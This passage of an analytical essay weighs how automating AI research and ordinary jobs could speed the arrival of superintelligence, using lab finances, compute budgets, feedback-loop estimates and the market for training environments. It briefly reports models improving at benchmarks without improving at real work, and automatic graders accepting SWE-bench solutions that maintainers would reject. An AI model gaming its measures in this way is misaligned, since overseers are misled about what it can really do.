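| GPT-6 Sol | $1.26 | Less than 3 points higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.09 | Lower |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.96 | Less than 3 points higher |
| Claude Fable 5 | $8.19 | Lower |

The vendor produced these figures itself, on a test that it designed. It also ran the four general models at their maximum reasoning setting, which is expensive. At a lower setting, they might have cost much less and scored almost as well.

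Even if the figures are right, specialisation probably accounts for little of the saving. If GLM-5.3 Flash costs the same per token as Ultramarine, and the 6.5% reduction applies to these tasks too, the original model would cost about 14 cents per task. Ultramarine would be cheap mainly because its developer started with a cheap general model.

The training method matters more for the dispute about skills. Most professional work has no automatic test, so Paper Instruments has another AI model judge the work against a detailed list of criteria. In one task, a note to a company's board must separate what the board can approve immediately from what the lawyers still have to clear. If the criterion were only "a useful forecast update", notes that left out half of this would pass, but requiring a particular phrase would make good notes fail. If such criteria work well, laboratories can train AI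 in many skills that once seemed too vague to grade.

But the company avoided the unstated context that Patel emphasises. It decided against training on records of real users' requests, partly because users leave so much out. Someone who asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies may mean the top ten by revenue, and a grader built from that request would penalise a reasonable answer that ranked them by market value. An employee would know which ranking the boss meant, or would ask. The company generated all its tasks artificially so that each was clear enough to grade.

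Ultramarine is one product, but many companies have the same incentive to build on a general model. The model gives a small company most of the ability it needs, and a better model lets it make a better product the next time. Specialised AI built this way depends on continued progress in general AI, so its success is poor evidence that businesses could automate most jobs without further improvements to general models.

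## Does it matter which jobs are automated?

AI companies employ programmers and researchers to build their models, so a model that does some of this work can help its developer finish the next one sooner. A model that answers customers' questions doesn't directly speed up development, because answering customers is not part of building a model. This difference appears in *R*, the research feedback term in the sum of the five routes.

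### How much does faster coding speed up research?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. The researchers spend 40 days writing code, 30 running experiments and waiting for the results, and 30 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 4 days instead of 40 and the whole project takes 64, so research runs about 1.56 times as fast (100/64). Even instant coding would raise this only to 1.67, because the other 60 days of work would remain.

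| Work that AI makes ten times faster | Length of the project (days) | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 100 | 1.00 |
| Coding | 64 | 1.56 |
| Coding and decisions | 37 | 2.70 |
| Coding, decisions and experiments | 10 | 10.00 |

This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the benefit of speeding up the rest. At Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

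The table assumes that the laboratory has enough chips. A team that codes faster will want to run more experiments, but if the chips are already busy 80% of the time, the laboratory can run at most 1.25 times as many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) estimates that limited computing power cuts the return on extra research effort to roughly a third. AI can ease the shortage somewhat by rewriting code so that each experiment needs fewer chips.

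The effect of automating office work falls somewhere between that of automating coding and that of automating customer support. Office work isn't part of AI research, but Surge AI found that training a model on it improved the model's programming.

### Erdil and Barnett's case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people were paying too much attention to AI's effect on research. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics credits private research and development (R&D) with about 0.2 percentage points of annual productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, which Erdil and Barnett doubled to allow for public research. Labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year over the same period, so R&D explains about a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment,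 and most of the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI can do both, Erdil and Barnett expect most of its value to come from ordinary work.

They also thought AI would automate most ordinary jobs before it could do everything a researcher does. They judged that AI could do six of 14 medical scientists' tasks with abstract reasoning alone, in which they included writing and coding. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight tasks require abilities such as handling samples, operating equipment or managing a long project. An AI with all these abilities could do most other jobs too, and would probably have started doing them already.

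Their third argument is the only one directly about the speed of AI progress. Research needs experiments as well as ideas, so a huge supply of AI researchers might soon run short of chips. How soon depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If research effort *L* and computing power *K* combined in the same way, with equal weights, research output *Q* would be:

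$$Q = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{0.7} \approx -0.43$$

If all three quantities start at 1 and *K* stays there, *Q* can never exceed about 5, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. An elasticity of 1 or more would remove this ceiling. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself, which is a large gap because the conclusion depends on it. Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think a runaway improvement in software is possible despite limited hardware.

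The medical example is a poor guide to AI research, which people do mostly at a computer. Critics of the article also gave several reasons why companies might automate AI research earlier than other office jobs. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could save money even if the AI was expensive to run. An AI researcher can be less reliable than a surgeon, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Few regulations require a human to do AI research, and the companies developing AI already understand the work and have records of it.

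AI can also speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job, as the 1.56 in the table shows. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Paleka, 2025) lists tasks that laboratories could teach AI without any new discovery in machine learning. They include turning instructions into code, running experiments, fixing minor failures, looking for bugs and noticing strange results. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and a laboratory can record its own staff doing them. Paleka concludes that tests of whether AI can do research alone are a poor measure of how much it is helping researchers.

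Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where AI's economic value will come from, that is little evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. If AI did $1 trillion of ordinary work in a year and $10 billion of AI research, the research would make up only about 1% of the value but could have much more effect on how soon the next model appears. Their company, Mechanize, began with software engineering, one of the occupations most useful for building AI.

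### How much are the laboratories gaining?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides the scale for the index and divides the work into more than sixty tasks, such as watching training runs for problems. At level 0, AI adds nothing. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at level 5 it needs little or no human involvement.

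Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. All these figures come from Anthropic, which compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the ratings.

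Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. The index measures who does the work, but a laboratory's speed also depends on how much time this saves. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads used to take 26% of research time and is now ten times faster. If nothing else changed, research would run about 1.3 times as fast. If Claude also made the 64% or so of work at level 3, which people and Claude do together, one and a half times faster, research would run about 1.8 times as fast. The difference comes entirely from this shared work, and Anthropic's index doesn't measure how much faster it has become. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress is close to the higher figure.

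OpenAI made a similar claim in early September, saying it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still directed the system and set the priorities, and OpenAI again relied on its own measurements. In July it had reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thinks AI coding is worth a lot of computing power, but not how much research resulted.

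AI models did less well on harder tests. In one experiment, METR asked six models to improve the code for training NanoGPT, a small language model. People had already made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated very roughly that paying people for each further 1% of speed would cost $2,500. METR let the models spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about a 4% gain. AI agents have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The task may have been unusually hard because people had already optimised the code heavily.

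Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of a set of problems that had delayed the company's researchers and engineers. That figure dates from about May 2026, and newer models may do much better. Ramez Naam's later figures for real work at OpenAI also raise doubts about whether AI can do the harder parts of research. If AI's share of research rises while its ability to handle long tasks improves slowly, AI may mainly be taking over the easier tasks. Research would still speed up, but its pace would remain limited by how fast people could do the rest.

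### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues, economists and AI researchers who include two METR staff, ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, which helps researchers find still better algorithms, but each improvement may also be harder to find than the last. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

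- **The return to research** is the growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. The paper assumes that both efficiency and effort triple every year, which makes the return 1.
- **The effect of capability on research** is how much more productive research becomes when a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises by one point.
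- **The effect of algorithms on capability** is about 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

The product exceeds 1 only if the second number exceeds 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. If AI gave no help before then, the gain per point is ln(4)/16, or about 9%, and the product of the three numbers is about 0.56. The researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would make the true product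 lower.

The feedback matters even when the product is below 1. If an outside improvement, such as hiring more researchers, raises algorithmic efficiency by one unit, the loop adds another 0.56 units, then 0.56² or 0.32, and so on, for an eventual total of about 2.3. Automating research could therefore bring superintelligence much closer without setting off a self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the same two effects using a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, and finds that more productive research can speed up AI progress without pushing that number above 1.

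The 0.56 is also very sensitive to assumptions. Each of these changes uses figures from the paper and leaves everything else the same:

| Assumption | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.56 |
| AI makes staff twice as productive instead of four times | 0.28 |
| The whole fourfold gain came during the last nine of the 16 points | 1.00 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |

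The twofold figure is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and the tenfold figure is one of several published estimates of algorithmic progress. The third row matters because AI's help with research has probably grown faster recently than it did at first, so an average over the whole period may understate the current effect. In a note for METR (2026), the two staff members call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), however, finds the most extreme kind of runaway growth harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. It also emphasises how long each pass through the loop takes. If two laboratories had equally good AI researchers, but one took six months to turn a discovery into a better model and the other took three weeks, the second would progress faster.

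A rapid acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts the cost of that process to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are inexpensive to check, such as in making code run faster, but some of those improvements have limits. For example, code that already uses chips at 50% of their maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

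### What happens to the other jobs?

The loop requires only the abilities useful for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities, and point out that they could improve quickly while the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy improve slowly. A laboratory could then have AI that is superhuman at programming but still mediocre at running a shop.

Paleka thinks laboratories are effectively choosing this order. He wrote in 2025 that every serious AI company was trying to automate AI research and had little reason to automate anything else, except to earn or raise money. He expected this steady effort to produce fairly steady progress in automating research. Teachers and novelists would notice little for some time, then see AI improve abruptly at their work once the laboratories had finished automating research and turned to other jobs. He thought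 that for a year or two, public models would be much worse at such jobs than they could be with more training.

If he is right, the lead time for ordinary jobs could be very short, because laboratories would automate them only when superintelligence might already be close. Companies that sell simulated offices now would lengthen that lead time, even if they also brought superintelligence slightly closer. The market only partly fits his account. Companies such as Deeptune already simulate other office jobs, though laboratories may want that data mainly for products that make money.

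In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that the other jobs would follow so easily. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. Reed thinks AI becomes good at what it can practise, and that a data centre full of automated researchers would have little to practise on except benchmarks, so the models would keep scoring higher without becoming much better at work outside the laboratory.

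Programming is an exception because the internet contains the work itself, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to teaching AlphaZero chess from commentary instead of from games. A more efficient learning method wouldn't help if there were no relevant data. Simulations might not help either, because the automated researchers could not tell whether a simulation of an unfamiliar job was accurate. Some information, such as whether customers will like a new product, doesn't exist until somebody tries to sell it. Reed notes that even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

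He also cites Mechanize's statement that one of its engineers spends about a week building an environment to correct one failure in a leading model. He takes this as a sign that progress comes one skill at a time, and wrote in May that he had seen no compelling evidence of reinforcement learning generalising much beyond the skills it trains. Surge AI's later experiments are some evidence that it does. Reed's argument is most convincing for work that models can learn little about in simulated offices, such as politics or starting a business. It is weaker for accounting or document review, which a company can simulate fairly well.

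Automated researchers might also find a way for AI to learn an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does. Reed doubts that they could judge a new learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Cunningham and colleagues think a system optimizing only for benchmark scores might discover such a method anyway. Nobody has tested this, and the disagreement may be the most important one about whether automating AI research would be enough to produce superintelligence.

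Reed concludes that AI can become generally superhuman only by working throughout the economy, and he finds this reassuring. But if he is right, ordinary job automation matters more to superintelligence, because every company that puts AI into shops, hospitals and factories may be supplying the experience AI lacks, as long as the data gets back to the laboratories.

### Which kinds of work matter most?

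This ranking is an estimate of how much automating each kind of work would hasten superintelligence, leaving aside the revenue from automation. It is a judgement based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured these effects side by side.

| Rank | Kind of work | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choosing AI experiments and interpreting the results | Limits progress once coding is fast, and determines how well a laboratory uses its chips |
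| 2 | Coding, running and monitoring AI experiments | Takes much of researchers' time, and is often easy to grade |
| 3 | Building training tasks and graders | Lets laboratories teach models many other skills sooner |
| 4 | Other software engineering | Uses many of the same skills as AI research |
| 5 | Designing and manufacturing chips | Relieves the shortage of computing power, but slowly |
| 6 | Long, varied office work | May improve programming and persistence |
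| 7 | Routine customer support | Teaches few skills that AI research needs |

AI is probably having more effect through the second kind of work than the first, because it is already good at coding. It may be catching up at research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues recount that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These figures are also self-reported, and a model that usually makes the better choice at a given point in a project may still be unable to plan a whole project.

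The third kind of work is what Mechanize's own engineers do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design future environments. If AI did this well, teaching a model each new job would take less work, and Reed's week of engineering for every failure would no longer be much of an obstacle.

Automating chip work ranks below automating research coding mainly because its benefits take longer to arrive. A laboratory can use improved training code the same day, but an improved chip must first be manufactured. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats better software, better chip technology and greater chip production as separate feedback loops. If computing power turns out to be the main limit on AI progress, as Erdil and Barnett suspect, chip work should rank higher and research coding lower.

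Office work's rank is the least certain. It would be higher if Surge's results hold for the largest models, or if Reed is right that laboratories can't get the necessary experience any other way. It would be lower if laboratories could teach the same persistence with long puzzles, as the experiments with artificial environments suggest. A job's title is also only a rough guide to its effect on AI research. A simulated accounting office in which the model has to repair the accounting software is partly a software engineering environment, and its effect will depend on how much software engineering it includes.

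## Do the revenue and demand from automation speed up frontier AI or compete with it?

Automating customer support teaches a model few skills that AI research needs, but the revenue can still fund that research. Diversion (*D*) works against this funding effect (*F*), because the same work uses chips and engineers that could have gone to more general AI. Anthropic published detailed accounts before it went public in November 2026, so we can now compare the two effects at one leading laboratory.

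### From customers to chips

Anthropic's early focus on training its models to code brought it a steady stream of business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes much of the company's recent growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, so Anthropic earns more as Claude does more of their work.

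The table gives results for July to September 2026. Anthropic's figures come from its prospectus, as reported in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the revenue, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) relays a report of the loss.

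| | Anthropic | OpenAI (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |

The comparison is rough because the two companies have calculated revenue differently in the past. Mills (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. That is hard to reconcile with revenue of $10 billion in a quarter, or $40 billion a year, unless sales rose very steeply at the end of the quarter.

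Investors have supplied Anthropic with far more money than customers have. Its revenue from the start of 2023 to the end of September 2026 was about $38 billion. By then it had raised $141.1 billion from investors, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the November share sale raised another $81.3 billion and valued the company at around $2 trillion. Part of the proceeds, however, was due to go to existing shareholders.

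That valuation is about 30 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Investors are evidently paying for what they expect AI to earn, so successful automation probably helps frontier AI more by sustaining their expectations than through the revenue itself. But some of them may be investing because of the research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic might therefore have raised part of the capital even if Claude had been no use for jobs such as accounting.

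Much of the money goes to chips. By early November, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to multi-year purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### How much of the computing goes to research?

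If customers used most of the new chips, all this spending would do little for research. At Anthropic they use a minority, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The last two rows here are that outlet's estimates:

| Billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
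| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free use of Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic spent at most 44% of its computing budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. The budget grew by $6.6 billion over that year, and about 70% of the increase went to training, research and internal use. Internal use includes staff running Claude for any purpose, so some of this computing was for ordinary business.

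OpenAI's split in 2024 was similar. Epoch AI estimates that it spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training and $1.8 billion on serving customers. These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs across several years. The estimates also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

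OpenAI spends only about a tenth of its research computing on the final training runs of released models, and this is not unusual. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Extra revenue therefore mostly pays for experiments, which are likely to limit the pace of research once AI has made coding fast.

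### When does serving customers crowd out research?

Anthropic treats its chips as a single pool and buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. It told investors that it has never had enough capacity to meet customer demand. So in the short run, serving customers leaves fewer chips for researchers.

How much research gains from serving customers depends on the profit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic brought in $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, and kept about $4.50 of that after paying for computing, sales partners and marketing. A year earlier, it kept only about two cents for each dollar spent.

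Suppose a laboratory moves 10,000 chips from research to customers for a year. At the 2026 rate of profit, the surplus would pay for about 45,000 chips for a year at the same price. At the 2025 rate, it would pay for roughly 200. Serving customers in early 2025 was thus almost pure diversion, except that a growing business impressed investors. By 2026 it could pay for several times the research it displaced. (These are averages, and the next customer may be less profitable than the existing ones.)

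The extra chips may also cost more. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts, and it expects to use more soon, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). If short-term chips cost twice as much, the surplus in the example would buy 22,500 chips instead of 45,000, which is still more than research gave up.

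The wait for new chips is a bigger problem. If chips take a year or more to arrive and superintelligence is less than a year away, they come too late to replace the research that the laboratory gave up, and serving customers would delay superintelligence. If superintelligence is five years away, serving customers probably hastens it, because the laboratory has time to spend the profits. Short-term rental shortens the wait, but only for companies that can find chips to rent.

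Some of those chips come from other frontier laboratories. Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month once they are all running. SpaceXAI could have used them to train its own frontier models. Demand for Claude has moved this computing capacity from one frontier developer to another, and the effect on the date of superintelligence depends on which of them would have made more progress with it.

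Laboratories can also outbid companies that aren't working on frontier AI for computing power. Epoch AI finds that the leading laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory owned about a third of the world total, but divided it among frontier AI, cloud customers and other internal uses. Revenue from automation could shift some computing power from other uses to frontier models even if chip production didn't increase.

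There is a technical reason for training and serving to grow together as well. A developer can improve a model's answers by spending more on training or by spending more computing on each answer. In a simple case, doubling the training budget halves the computing that each answer needs. If *T* is the training budget and *N* measures customer demand, the total cost is:

$$C = T + \frac{N}{T}$$

The cost is lowest when *T* equals the square root of *N*, which is also where the developer spends equal amounts on training and serving. If demand quadruples, the developer should double both budgets. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses evidence about this trade-off to argue that the two budgets should be roughly equal. Actual spending matches this only loosely, since OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training runs in 2024 and $1.8 billion on serving.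 But more customers still give a developer a reason to train a better model.

Engineers are harder to add than chips. An engineer who spends a month adapting a model to a bank's paperwork can't spend that month on experiments, and hiring a replacement takes time. Automation work may therefore divert engineers from research for longer than it diverts chips, though the accounts contain much less information about how engineers spend their time.

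### Does extra money still matter?

Mowshowitz doesn't worry much about the money that job automation brings to AI laboratories, and his later review of Anthropic's finances gives good evidence for this view. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. Earning another $10 million from processing invoices won't lead the company to train a larger model. It is short of chips, and it has already ordered most of those it will use next year.

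The case is weaker over several years. Anthropic's commitments for the 12 months after September come to $69.8 billion, which it could pay from savings. By the end of 2030 they come to about $447.5 billion, more than three times the cash and short-term investments it held in September. Even with all the proceeds of the share sale, it would have less than half of what it needs. The rest must come from customers, or from investors who expect customers to provide it.

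Anthropic can also give up some of its capacity if demand is lower than expected. From early 2027, it can cancel the SpaceXAI contract with 90 days' notice, according to Tom's Hardware. But it must pay for much of its other capacity even if it goes unused.

OpenAI depends more heavily on new funding. Its leaked accounts for 2025 show $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026, its losses reportedly still exceeded its revenue. If investors stopped believing in automation, OpenAI would probably have to cut research quickly.

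Mowshowitz therefore seems right about small additions of money, but the argument doesn't extend to the automation business as a whole. Suppose a laboratory's research computing triples every year, and revenue from automation permanently adds 20% to it. The laboratory would reach any given amount of computing about two months sooner (ln(1.2)/ln(3) ≈ 0.17 years). Research would speed up by less, since it also needs people and ideas.

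The gain could be larger if AI did much of the research, because the same chips would then run AI researchers as well as experiments. According to Rijo, Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

### The market for simulated workplaces

Laboratories spend some of their money on job data, and several companies are competing to sell it to them. In July 2026, the training data company Mercor bought Deeptune for an undisclosed price (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor's network of more than five million experts writes tasks and the checks that grade them. Deeptune had spent two years building copies of hundreds of business applications, where models could attempt such tasks. Mercor was already a customer, and its chief executive,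 Brendan Foody, had personally invested in Deeptune in March with a purchase in mind.

Foody thinks models can now learn almost any task that someone can define and score clearly, so the main constraint is the supply of environments. His company, Mercor, sells environments, which gives him a stake in this view, but investors seem to agree. Riley cites a Bloomberg report that Mercor was in early talks to raise money at a valuation of about $20 billion, double its value the previous October.

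Smaller companies are raising money too. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their code, support tickets and email, has raised $40 million. Its backers include people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Stanciuc reports that Patronus AI raised $50 million in June to test agents in simulated settings, and that micro1 said in October it would spend $1 billion on company data for building environments.

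### What is a training task worth?

Mechanize has argued that laboratories should pay much more for each training task. In August 2025, *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) predicted that within about a year laboratories would be spending a few thousand dollars per task on their flagship models. It argued that computing and data complement each other, so it makes little sense for a laboratory to buy a poor task for $100 if it is going to spend $2,400 on computing to train a model on it.

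They based the $2,400 on their expectation that an attempt at a typical task would grow from about 100,000 tokens to about 500,000 within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, an attempt would cost $7.50. Making 64 attempts at a task in one training run would cost $480, and using the task in five runs would cost $2,400.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made lower assumptions about the cost of each attempt in Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025):

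| | Mechanize | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost per attempt | $7.50 | $0.10 to $1 |
| Attempts at a task in one run | 64 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Computing cost per task in one run | $480 | $10 to $1,000 |
| Computing cost per task over five runs | $2,400 | $50 to $5,000 |

The five-run figure for Greenblatt is an extrapolation, since he said only that labs could reuse environments. The totals overlap, but Mechanize assumed a few expensive attempts and Greenblatt many cheap ones. When the commenter jsd pointed Greenblatt to Mechanize's figures, he replied that labs also train on many shorter tasks, and that the price of tokens could easily be three times what the computing costs the labs. He thought Mechanize had overstated average spending per environment, perhaps tenfold or more.

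Anthropic's accounts suggest that the markup can be even larger. In the first half of 2026, it spent about 15% of its revenue on serving customers. At that ratio, an attempt using tokens that sell for $7.50 would cost about $1.10 to run, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. When chips are scarce, the attempt costs the laboratory the full $7.50, because it could have sold those tokens to a customer. It gives up much less if the chips would have been idle.

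Mechanize's argument also depends on better tasks being worth the extra money. A $2,000 task could teach a model far more than a $100 one, or only slightly more, and we can't tell which from the computing bill. Small models have learned a good deal from automatically generated environments that cost a few dollars each, so laboratories may not need to buy so many expensive ones.

Greenblatt mainly considered whether better environments would cause a sudden jump in AI progress, and he thought this unlikely. Companies had been improving their environments throughout late 2024 and 2025, so the existing trend already included the benefits. He compared these improvements to the many other advances that seem huge to the people working on them but together just keep progress on trend. He counted perhaps two advances in roughly 20 years that clearly broke the trend.

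Environments may still affect when superintelligence arrives. Greenblatt expected them to drive a substantial part of progress over the following year or two, and progress might fall below the trend if they stopped improving. But his argument suggests that laboratories would have good alternatives. He thought extra effort on environments would take effort away from other work that was almost as useful, so a laboratory that couldn't buy job data would put the money into something else and lose only the difference in usefulness.

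Later events aren't a clean test of Greenblatt's forecast. METR guesses that AI's help explains about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which leaves about 20% for everything else, including better environments. But some of AI's help may have been in building environments, which he expected to become more common gradually.

### What does one more supplier change?

Suppose post-training data is responsible for 30% of a year's progress towards superintelligence, and one company supplies 1% of that data. Both numbers are invented. If all the data is equally useful, a year of the company's work accounts for about one day of progress:

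$$365 \times 0.30 \times 0.01 \approx 1.1 \text{ days}$$

If others would have produced 70% of the effect anyway, the company would bring superintelligence forward by about eight hours a year, or less than two days over five years.

A 1% share is plausible for a small supplier. Greenblatt thought a leading AI company might reasonably spend $1 billion a year on environments. If three companies did so, Fleet's reported revenue of more than $60 million a year would give it about 2% of the market. But sales are an imperfect guide to how much a model learns, and the estimate is easy to change:

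| Assumption | Days of progress per year of supply |
|---|---|
| Original estimate, with 70% replaceability | 0.3 |
| Post-training data drives 60% of progress | 0.7 |
| Nobody else would have supplied the data | 1.1 |
| The company's data is ten times as useful as average | 3.3 |
| All three changes together | 22 |

The 30% could be too low in some years. According to Epoch AI, new post-training methods for reasoning, introduced around September 2024, let developers use roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute without losing performance. Greenblatt estimates that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth about half a year of progress, which would make a tenfold gain worth about ten months. However, most of that gain came from the methods themselves, and only part of it can be credited to companies that sold training tasks.

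A more serious weakness is that the calculation treats progress as a sum of small, separate contributions. If models lacked one ability that every long research project requires, and a single company's environments taught it, that company could matter far more than its share of the data suggests. If the laboratories or a rival would have needed four more months to teach the same ability, the company's effect could be about 120 days, several hundred times the original estimate. Diminishing returns to new environments would instead make the effect smaller than estimated.

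The industry as a whole has a larger effect than the small figure for one supplier suggests. On the same assumptions, all post-training data accounts for about 110 days of progress a year. If laboratories could get three-quarters of that benefit by spending the money on something else, the data would still bring superintelligence forward by about 27 days for every year they kept buying it. Data for simulated jobs is only part of the total, but even if it were just a third, it would bring superintelligence forward by about nine days for each of those years.

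## Could job automation lead the public or governments to slow AI down?

Laboratories can turn revenue into more capable models only while governments let them. Some people expect AI to take jobs, the job losses to turn voters against AI, and politicians to respond with laws that slow the leading laboratories. If so, *P*, the public response term, could be a long delay. But people might keep their jobs, lose them without turning against AI, or win laws that protect workers without slowing the laboratories.

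### Has AI cost people jobs?

AI does not seem to have caused widespread unemployment in the United States so far. The best evidence that it has hurt anyone concerns young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll company. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

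Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was widely used, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

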